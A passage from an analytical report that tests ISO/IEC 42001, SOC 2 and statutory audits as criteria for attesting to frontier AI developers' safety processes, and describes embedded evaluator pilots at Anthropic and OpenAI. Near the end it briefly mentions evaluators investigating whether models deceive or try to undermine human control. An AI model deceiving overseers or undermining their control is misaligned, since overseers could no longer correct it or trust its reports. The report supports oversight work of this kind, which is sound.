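Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the same order as ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Clause 4 requires the organisation to determine its role, what outsiders expect of it and the scope of its AI management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 staff, resources and records, and clause 8 carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits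 and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct its failures.

Most of the decisions that affect safety fall under clause 6:

1. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, which must help it to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It assesses the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies, including the consequences of foreseeable misuse.
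3. It uses the results in a risk assessment, which estimates the consequences and likelihood of each risk and compares the level of risk with the criteria.
4. It chooses controls, meaning measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares them with the list in Annex A to check that it has omitted nothing necessary.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding each one. Designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

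Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, regular review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | A process, records, effects on individuals and on society |
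| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User information, outside reports of harm, news of incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

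An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls and can add its own. The example developer might include control A.6.2.5, on deployment, because it releases models to customers. It might exclude A.10.3, on suppliers, on the ground that it builds everything itself. An auditor could check whether the deployment control works in practice and whether the reason for the exclusion is true.

Annex B gives guidance on each control and contains most of the standard's detail on testing and release. An organisation must consider this guidance, but it can modify it or use its own approach without having to explain the choice in its statement of applicability.

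### Accredited certification

An organisation can hire a certification body to audit its AI management system. If the system conforms, the body issues a certificate, which Dhiman says is typically valid for three years, with surveillance audits every year. An accreditation body checks the certification body. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited LRQA to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, reviews applicants with its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which goes through the rules for certification bodies clause by clause. One rule requires a certification body to keep authority over its own certification decisions.

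ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. These bodies may not advise their certification clients on AI management systems, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource certification work. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The certification body must also define the knowledge its team needs for the client's technical area. The minimum requirements for an individual auditor do not include experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

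A frontier developer might not want to show auditors its most sensitive material, such as the results of weapons-related tests. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ask in advance what the client will withhold and to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client arranges access.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the example developer could not use its certificate to label a model as safe.

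This scheme is some evidence that independent auditors can apply ISO/IEC 42001. But accreditation bodies assess the certifiers, and approving a certifier does not show that the standard has the four attributes of suitable criteria. A practitioner would still have to evaluate the standard against those attributes before giving an attestation opinion.

### Objectivity

ISO and IEC's subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepared the text. National standards bodies take part in such work through technical committees (ISO, 2023, foreword). They also comment and vote on drafts, and many consult the public. In March 2026 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged, which obliges standards bodies in 34 countries to issue it as a national standard. A practitioner could reasonably presume that the text is free from bias. That presumption is probably safer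 than it will be for the revised AI RMF, because no single government controls the content of ISO/IEC 42001.

The larger threat to objectivity is that the organisation sets its own scope, objectives and risk criteria. NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs GOVERN 1.3, which ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's own risk tolerance, with the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the developer the same freedom to choose its own risk tolerance that weakened the AI RMF as a benchmark.

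ISO/IEC 42001 limits this freedom more than the AI RMF does. An organisation must consider the consequences of its risks for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It must also justify the controls it leaves out, and an auditor can challenge a poor justification. But the text sets no limit on the risk managers may accept, and a note to clause 4.1 says that an organisation's role can determine how far the requirements apply to it.

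A practitioner could therefore accept the published text as objective, but would still have to examine the scope, risk criteria and exclusions for bias, as with any benchmarks a company wrote for itself.

### One late test and two possible scopes

The scope of the management system can determine whether auditors ever see a failure. Clause 4.3 lets an organisation set the system's boundaries, and a note in the definitions confirms that the system may cover only part of the organisation. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the accounting firm Sensiba, includes a sample scope statement for an imaginary company. The statement covers AI models that serve clients through the company's online platform and cites version 2.0 of the statement of applicability.

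Suppose the example developer adopts similar wording and limits its scope to models it provides to customers through its platform. It tested all ten models before customers used them. The three weeks of untested internal use would fall outside the scope, so the auditors would have no reason to examine them. The developer could hold a valid and accurate certificate for the whole year.

A careful certification body might object to this boundary, but nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 specifically requires a scope to include internal use. The body could point to clause 4.1, which requires the developer to consider the systems it uses as well as those it provides, and to the clause on the scope of certification in ISO/IEC 42006. When the developer sets its scope, it must also consider the expectations of interested parties, who could include regulators and the public, but it decides which of those expectations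 its management system will address.

If internal use were within the scope, the auditors would probably record a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement. The developer's promise to test every model before any use would count as a requirement if the developer had written it into its management system documents. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control its processes according to the criteria it has set for them. The access logs and test records would show that the developer had not done so for one model.

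Clause 10.2 would then require the developer to correct the failure, deal with any consequences of the three weeks, find out why its staff had access before the test, and check whether similar failures existed or could occur. The developer might change its systems so that nobody could open a new model until a completed test was on file, and it would have to review whether the change had worked. It might well keep its certificate, depending partly on how serious the auditors considered the nonconformity.

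The auditors would have a weaker case if the developer had never made the promise. They could cite clause 8.4, which requires an impact assessment when an organisation proposes significant changes, and argue that a new model is such a change. But the developer could satisfy that clause with a written analysis of possible harms, without running any experiments on the model.

### Measurability

Competent auditors should usually agree on whether a required process exists. They can check whether the developer has a statement of applicability and whether its records show that it carried out internal audits at the intervals it planned. Because the standard also requires the developer to implement its controls, auditors can check whether staff followed the controls as well as whether they are documented. In this respect ISO/IEC 42001 is more measurable than the AI RMF.

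Determining whether a process is good enough is much harder. Control A.6.2.5 requires an organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", but does not specify what makes them appropriate. Control A.6.2.4 requires it to define and document measures for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose), and to specify criteria for using them. Only Annex B calls for evaluating the system against those criteria, and it recommends this ("should") rather than requiring it.

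The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A requirement to be effective therefore does not set a minimum quality for those activities. Clause 8.3, for example, requires an organisation to verify that its plan for treating risks is effective, but a developer that planned a weak test, ran it on schedule and got the result it expected would have been effective in this sense.

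The best basis for judging quality is clause 6.1.2, which requires that repeated risk assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". An auditor could argue that a test of ten textbook questions cannot give a valid estimate of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Another auditor might accept the same test because the developer had documented it and applied it in the same way to every model. The first auditor's argument is sensible, but the standard does not explain how to judge the validity of such a test, so the two could not use it to settle their scientific disagreement.

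ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore measurable enough for an opinion on whether a management system exists and operates as the standard requires, but not for one on whether a developer's safety processes are adequate. The first opinion would still require some judgement about words such as "appropriate".

### Completeness

The standard touches on all six safety processes, some only in the guidance. Decisions on release and internal use form a single process, but the table gives them separate rows because the standard treats them differently.

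| Safety process | What the standard contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Clause 6.1.4 on foreseeable misuse; A.6.2.4 on verification and validation | Any named dangerous capability; a minimum quality of test |
| Risk thresholds | Clause 6.1.1 on risk criteria | Capability levels fixed in advance; a set response when a model reaches one |
| Safeguards | Clauses 8.1 and 8.3 on the effectiveness of controls and risk treatment | A required strength; tests against determined attackers |
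| Security of model weights | "Model stealing" as an example of a threat, in the guidance only | A specific control for protecting weights |
| Decisions on release | A.6.2.5 on requirements before deployment; approvals and sign-offs in the guidance | Who decides, on what evidence, and which results should prevent release |
| Decisions on internal use | A.9.2 on processes for responsible use; "required approvals" as an example in the guidance | A test before first use |
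| Incident response | Clause 10.2 on correction; A.8.3 on outside reports of harm; A.8.4 on telling users about incidents | Deadlines; a general duty to inform authorities |

The standard covers internal use better than the AI RMF does. The guidance on A.9.2 expressly includes systems an organisation built itself, and suggests that the organisation decide which approvals it needs before using one. The example developer could build a sound rule on this basis, but it could also comply by requiring an approval that its staff could give without any test results.

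The lack of a control for model weights is more surprising, given how much of the management system resembles ISO/IEC 27001. None of the 38 reference controls deals specifically with security. A developer that assessed the risk of weight theft as unacceptable would have to add its own controls, and Annex D suggests running an information security management system alongside the AI one. A practitioner would probably need ISO/IEC 27001 or the AICPA's trust services criteria for this part of the work.

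A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but the people at risk from a dangerous model may not be its users. Under the guidance, applicable laws and contracts determine whether authorities are notified. The guidance does recommend that staff be able to report concerns anonymously and without reprisals, which could reveal a failure that managers would prefer to ignore.

The standard may well be complete for a customer who wants to know whether a supplier manages AI in an orderly way. But it omits factors that would change the conclusion of a regulator or a member of the public concerned about severe risks. The most important are the quality of the tests and the level of danger at which the developer must stop.

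### Relevance

A management system is somewhat relevant to severe risks. The example developer had a good rule and failed to follow it once, and internal audits and corrective action can prevent that kind of failure. A company without these practices could have excellent tests and still forget to run them. Conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a developer looks for its own mistakes, and that evidence deserves some weight.

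ISO/IEC 42001 contains much less about whether the developer is looking for the right dangers. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services, and it does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control. Annex C lists safety as one of eleven possible objectives, with a definition that covers danger to human life and health. But the annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements, and each organisation determines which objectives are relevant to it.

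Comparisons with the EU's AI Act have a similar limit. Article 17 requires a quality management system from providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. Dhiman matches this article mainly to clauses 4 and 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 and the governance controls in Annex A. He matches the Act's risk management rules to clause 6.1, and its rules on monitoring and incident reporting to clauses 9 and 10. But he concludes that a certificate does not establish that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. The Act regulates particular systems according to their purpose, while the standard governs the organisation, so a control that works for the whole organisation may not meet a duty that applies to one system.

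Under Article 40 of the Act, conformity with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC did not by itself make ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard. In a comparison that dates from after the adoption, Dhiman describes the harmonised standards as still to come.

His comparison also suggests how the standard could be made more relevant. He notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Clause 5.2 requires an organisation to commit to meeting applicable requirements, and clause 6.2 requires its objectives to take them into account. If a law set capability thresholds for frontier models, a developer would have to bring them into its management system, and auditors would have an outside reference point like the one accounting rules provide for COSO.

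### Availability

The users of a report must be able to see the criteria, and anyone who wants ISO/IEC 42001 normally has to buy it. ISO (2025) also charges 159 Swiss francs for the rules for certification bodies. Having to buy ISO/IEC 42001 probably does not make it unavailable in the sense that attestation standards intend, since COSO also sells its full framework. But it is inconvenient for readers of a public report, and copyright would make it difficult for a practitioner to reprint the requirements in the report.

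Access to the developer's own documents is a more serious problem. A reader who has bought the standard still doesn't know the developer's scope, its risk criteria or the controls it has excluded. Under clause 6.1.3, an organisation makes its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability but need not reproduce its contents.

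In an attestation, these documents would be part of the criteria. The practitioner would therefore have to persuade the developer to publish them or include them in the report, or else restrict the report to readers who already had them.

### An opinion on the management system and an opinion on safety

The accounting profession has already considered using the standard in this way. An appendix to *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper by EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), says that an assurance provider "could use" the IAASB's ISAE 3000 to evaluate an AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The appendix calls this a case study, but it describes a possible engagement rather than one that took place.

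The paper lists the four attributes of suitable criteria but does not test ISO/IEC 42001 against them. It also warns that vague and subjective criteria can make assurance difficult. Richard Jackson, an EY leader who co-wrote the paper, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors need to supplement both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, so the appendix does not show that EY considers the standard enough on its own.

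Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that ISO/IEC 42001 answers "a different question" from whether an AI system behaves as its maker claims. A company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, and an audit of its management system would not catch the bias. Brown recommends certification for an organisation's governance and ISAE 3000 engagements for technical claims about particular systems.

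The two positions are compatible. Brown accepts that an ISAE 3000 engagement can also examine a process, such as whether a company follows a quality management system. EY and ACCA distinguish assessments of governance and conformity from assessments of performance, which measure how well a system works. Under either view, an accountant could attest to a developer's management system without giving an opinion on its models.

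A frontier developer's safety processes fall between Brown's two categories. An opinion on them would have to cover whether the tests can detect dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards can withstand an attack. A practitioner cannot settle these technical questions by confirming that the developer has a process. The opinion would not have to establish that a model is safe, just as an opinion on financial controls does not have to establish that a company is profitable.

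| Subject of the opinion | What readers would learn about the example developer | Could ISO/IEC 42001 serve as the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| The management system | Whether the developer assessed its risks, applied its chosen controls and corrected failures within a stated scope | Yes, if readers can see the scope, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability |
| The safety processes | Whether its tests, thresholds, safeguards and other processes were good enough to find and limit severe risks | No. The standard sets no minimum quality for them and leaves some of them largely to the guidance |
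| The safety of a model | Whether a particular model was safe enough for a particular use | No. The standard sets requirements for organisations, not for the behaviour of models |

A practitioner who accepted an engagement on the management system would have to word the report carefully. If the example developer had left internal use out of scope, a heading such as "Independent assurance on AI safety" would mislead almost every reader. A fairer report would name the customer platform in its first sentence, state that the work did not cover the company's own use of its models, and give no opinion on whether any model was safe.

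## What certificates, attestation reports and audits have shown

Companies began announcing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in late 2024. Accountants have judged companies against security frameworks for years, and auditors in Europe and New York have had to derive criteria from statutes. None of this work amounts to an opinion on whether a frontier developer's safety processes are adequate, but it shows how much readers learn from such reports and how much their content depends on who decides what the auditors examine.

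### Developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

At least five companies that build frontier models or sell access to them have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the first large cloud provider to do so. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name the certification body. Google Cloud followed a month later (Manfra, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, 2024), and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists the products covered. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January. Microsoft describes what its certified system covers, as does OpenAI on its *Security & privacy* page, but neither gives a date.

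| Company | Announced | Stated scope | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | Schellman |
| Google Cloud | December 18, 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not stated |
| Anthropic | January 13, 2025 | Its "AI management system", with no products or processes listed | Schellman |
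| Microsoft | No date given | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models sold through Azure, and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
| OpenAI | No date given | AI models and products for consumers and businesses, with OpenAI acting as both producer and provider | Not stated |

The scopes that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft publish are lists of products and services. Microsoft also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as certified on a separate page. Business customers can use these lists to check whether a product falls under the certified management system, but not to see which of the company's activities the auditors examined. For example, Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, and a certificate for the service does not establish that anyone examined how those developers trained or tested their models.

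Some of the companies' wording could mislead a reader on this point. Microsoft's certificate concerns only its management system, but the company writes that its certification demonstrates that the models it sells through Azure "are validated by an independent third party". That sounds as if somebody tested the models.

OpenAI's scope is the broadest of the five. Under the standard, companies that design and develop AI are producers, so the scope covers building models and could include tests for dangerous capabilities. But using AI is a separate role under the standard, and OpenAI does not list it. If the example developer adopted the same wording, its ten models would be in scope, but its auditors might still exclude three weeks of use by its own staff.

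A statement of applicability would help settle such questions. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists one, but the notices beside it concern ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated July 28, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among its audit programmes, perhaps because the table is about security and privacy.

OpenAI's account of its severe-risk processes gives little reason to think that the certificate covers them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company sorts models into risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company says this work is "informed by" standards including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, which is a much weaker claim than conformity. The only outside audits the framework names concern security. OpenAI assesses the framework itself at least once a year and "may" seek outside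 experts' opinions on particular risks or safeguards.

OpenAI cites its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and its accountants' reports as support for a security programme that protects model weights. The published scopes of both list the company's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) and its ChatGPT services for organisations. The weights of an unreleased model might sit on systems outside those scopes, and readers cannot tell from the public descriptions whether they do.

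Anthropic connects its certificate more closely to severe risks. In its announcement, it presents the certification as building on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. On its transparency page, last updated on July 23, 2026, Anthropic lists the certificate among its methods for assessing catastrophic and other risks, and writes that such certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". It does not specify which frameworks. In a help article about its commercial products, Anthropic lists the certificate alongside its security credentials. The entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not state the certificate's scope.

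None of the five companies expressly includes severe-risk processes in these descriptions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's certificates may cover some of these processes, since both companies build models under the systems the certificates describe. But that is an inference, and even if it is correct, it doesn't establish how closely the auditors examined the processes.

A certificate with a narrower scope can be clearer. IBM's certificate covers the management system for Granite, its family of open language models, so readers know which models are involved. However, they do not learn what tests IBM ran on those models or whether the results were acceptable.

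According to Patil, AWS completed its first yearly follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings. This is some evidence that AWS kept its management system running, but it would be stronger if readers knew how often such audits produce findings. Companies apply for certification when they expect to pass, choose what the management system covers, and have little reason to announce a failure. The published certificates therefore show that auditors can apply ISO/IEC 42001 at companies of this kind, but because they record only passes, they cannot show whether the standard separates careful developers from careless ones.

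### SOC 2 reports with AI criteria added

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's attestation report on the controls of a service provider, such as a cloud company, judged against the AICPA's trust services criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and it lists the accountant's tests and results, so readers can see exceptions that would not appear on a certificate. If the example developer's testing rule were among the controls, and the accountant tested it on all ten models, the report would show one exception.

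The AICPA allows practitioners to extend a SOC 2 examination to additional subject matter and criteria, which firms market as "SOC 2+". Health care companies have used it to add HITRUST, a security framework for their industry, and cloud companies have added the Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls. A practitioner could add requirements from ISO/IEC 42001 or outcomes from the AI RMF in the same way, if the practitioner found them suitable.

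Readers have to check where in a SOC 2 report the AI framework appears, because the practitioner's opinion may not cover it. In a true SOC 2+ report, the opinion covers the added criteria. A company can instead include a table in an unaudited section at the back that matches its existing controls to the AI RMF's subcategories. A salesperson could truthfully describe either document as a SOC 2 report that addresses the AI RMF.

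A combined report would also have the limits of SOC 2. The practitioner judges whether controls gave reasonable assurance that the provider met its commitments to customers and the requirements of its system. A promise to the public about biological weapons may not be a commitment to customers, so someone would have to deliberately add it to the engagement. SOC 2 reports are also written for readers who already understand the service, mainly customers and their auditors, not for the general public.

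According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Only users with an account can open the report. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as separate credentials. Neither company describes its SOC 2 report as including criteria from ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF.

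In July 2025, two accounting bodies, the AICPA and CPA Canada, identified the lack of suitable criteria as an obstacle in a joint paper on assurance over AI. Four months earlier, the AICPA had told the White House that practitioners may look to the AI RMF when identifying criteria. These positions are compatible because a practitioner may consider a framework and then find it unsuitable. The paper deserves particular weight because accountants would gain work if the existing frameworks were good enough, so they have little reason to overstate the problem.

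### The precedent in cybersecurity

In 2017 the AICPA faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. Boards and investors wanted an independent opinion on how a whole company managed the risk of attack, and companies already used several security frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001. The AICPA introduced a new kind of examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which uses two sets of criteria.

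The first set, the AICPA's 19 description criteria, covers what the company discloses, including the information at risk, its security objectives, and how it assesses and monitors risks. The second set is for judging whether the controls were effective in achieving those objectives. Managers can use the AICPA's trust services criteria or choose others, and the AICPA named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 27001 as possibilities. A practitioner who accepts an alternative must determine that it is suitable and available.

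The AICPA thus accepted the two frameworks conditionally, and only for one half of the examination, not as substitutes for the description criteria. The description matters because both frameworks leave a company considerable freedom to decide which risks to tolerate. When the description is published with the opinion, readers can see what the company was trying to achieve and judge whether it aimed too low.

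This is the best precedent for using the AI RMF, because the two NIST frameworks have much the same form and NIST wrote neither for accountants. If practitioners can use one, the other might seem to qualify too.

But for many of the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes, NIST points to specific controls in older security standards, so two practitioners who disagree about an outcome on access to computers can consult the same detailed texts. Security specialists also broadly agree on what a competent test of a network involves. A practitioner assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has no comparable body of settled controls to consult. The precedent supports the AICPA's two-part design better than it supports the AI RMF itself. Under that design, the example developer would have to publish its rule for testing models before internal use, or reveal that it had none.

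### Audits against a statute

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year once the European Commission has designated them. Auditors report whether the company complied with each of its duties under the Act, and they must reach a reasonable level of assurance. Companies published the first reports in late 2024.

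The Act sets out duties but no criteria for auditing them. Some duties are easy to check, such as the requirement that a platform publish its number of users at least every six months, because any auditor could confirm the dates. Others are much less definite. Platforms must process reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and the largest must put in place "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society. An auditor has to decide how quickly a platform must process a report for that to be timely, and what evidence would show that a measure was effective.

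The Commission's rules for these audits, adopted in 2023, leave much of that work to the auditors. The company tells its auditors which benchmarks it used to monitor its own compliance. The auditors then state the criteria they applied to each duty and a materiality threshold, the size of departure that would change their conclusion. Their conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

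Auditors have reached different conclusions about the same duties on different platforms, but these results do not show whether they would disagree about the same platform, because each platform normally has one auditor. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, while X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting. If one platform passes on the handling of illegal content and another fails, the second may have handled reports badly, its auditor may have set stricter criteria, or both. To separate these explanations, two firms would have to audit the same platform for the same year without seeing each other's work, and the Act does not require that.

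The reports nonetheless show that audit firms will give opinions on loosely worded duties when a law requires companies to obtain them. But because each firm sets its own criteria, a reader who wants to compare two platforms must first compare the auditors' criteria and thresholds, duty by duty. The reports at least disclose those choices, so readers learn more from them than from a certificate alone. If a law told frontier developers only to test their models "in a timely manner", one firm might accept the example developer's three-week delay and another might not, even if both stated their criteria openly.

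New York City took the opposite approach in an earlier law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144 of 2021, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it for bias each year and must publish a summary. For the main calculation, the city's rules require the auditor to divide the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

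Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, so the criterion is highly measurable, but it is incomplete. The law sets no ratio at which a tool fails, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the result is acceptable. The required calculation also does not cover age or disability, and the auditor need not establish whether the tool identifies good employees.

Employers also had considerable control over whether an audit appeared. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law applies only to tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law, used no such tool, or had decided that its tool was exempt. A duty to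 audit "frontier models" could have the same weakness if developers decided which models counted.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside reviewers work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Most of these reviewers specialize in testing AI models, and their arrangements developed separately from the accounting profession's standards.

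Anthropic announced its first partner on September 18. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. An accountant would have to examine such a joint investment carefully before claiming independence from the company under review.

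In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of the company's reports on its own risks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can state publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

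This access could reveal failures that a certification audit would miss. A reviewer who worked at the example developer every day might notice within a week that staff were using an untested model, while certification auditors who visited once a year and kept to the stated scope might never find it.

OpenAI began with a set of shorter pilots. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their assignments:

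- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including how well they detect deception, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people at the company for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they can publicly explain the limits of their work.

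Both assignments bear more directly on severe risks than any published certificate does. Transluce's assignment is especially relevant because neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a minimum quality for a developer's tests.

Critics have focused on how much access the assessors will have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and is glad that the work is voluntary, but he also concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

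The published arrangements specify who gets access and who controls publication more clearly than how to judge what reviewers find. OpenAI has protocols for agreeing the scope of an assessment, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, but none is a benchmark for the quality of a safety process. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were "as yet, no standards" for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as an effort to turn existing standards into practical assessment criteria.

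The closest thing to published criteria is *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, one of the reviewers. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. The paper draws on auditing in other industries, and Apollo Research describes it as a minimal starting point. It covers only the risk that models covertly work against their developers, and no committee of experts has put it through due process.

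The proposal resembles an attestation because the developer makes a claim and an outsider tests it. By choosing what to claim, the developer keeps much of the control it has over the scope of a certificate. Staff at the example developer used one model for three weeks before it was tested, so an evaluator with the access logs could quickly refute a claim that the developer tests every model before anyone uses it. The same evaluator would have to confirm a narrower claim that it tests every model before public release. An embedded evaluator with the right to publish could at least report the earlier staff use as well.

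## Whether assessors scoring the same safety practices agree

The two practitioners who disagreed over MEASURE 2.6 were hypothetical, and real ones might not disagree in the same way. Criteria are measurable if competent assessors who use them ordinarily get materially similar results. Researchers could test this by giving several assessors the same criteria and evidence, but hardly anyone seems to have done so for developers' safety processes. However, several groups have separately scored the same companies, and researchers in neighbouring fields have measured agreement between assessors directly.

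### Twelve safety frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier in 2025, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

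Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A framework scores 0 if it does not mention the matter, 25 if it addresses it partially and 50 if it addresses it moderately. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so.

One researcher scored the criteria in the first three areas and another scored the governance criteria. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Their account of the process includes no agreement statistic, and they could hardly have calculated one, because only one person scored each criterion from scratch. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for all 780 scores, so another group could rescore the frameworks and compare the results.

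Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored third highest, at 24 per cent. The paper discloses this, but a practitioner who had helped to write a framework would have trouble claiming independence when assessing it.

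The researchers acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a checklist, and that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always clear. They assessed whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if they were too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

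A developer that wants an opinion against its own framework would need to make precise promises in it. Stelling and colleagues found that it is often difficult to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The example developer's promise to test each model before any use is much easier to check than most of what real frameworks contain.

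### The same companies under other graders

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December 2025, the same month as the SaferAI study. The institute gave eight outside experts evidence on eight companies and asked them for letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July, with seven experts and nine companies. Five companies appear in all three gradings.

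| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, December 2025, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, July 2026, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
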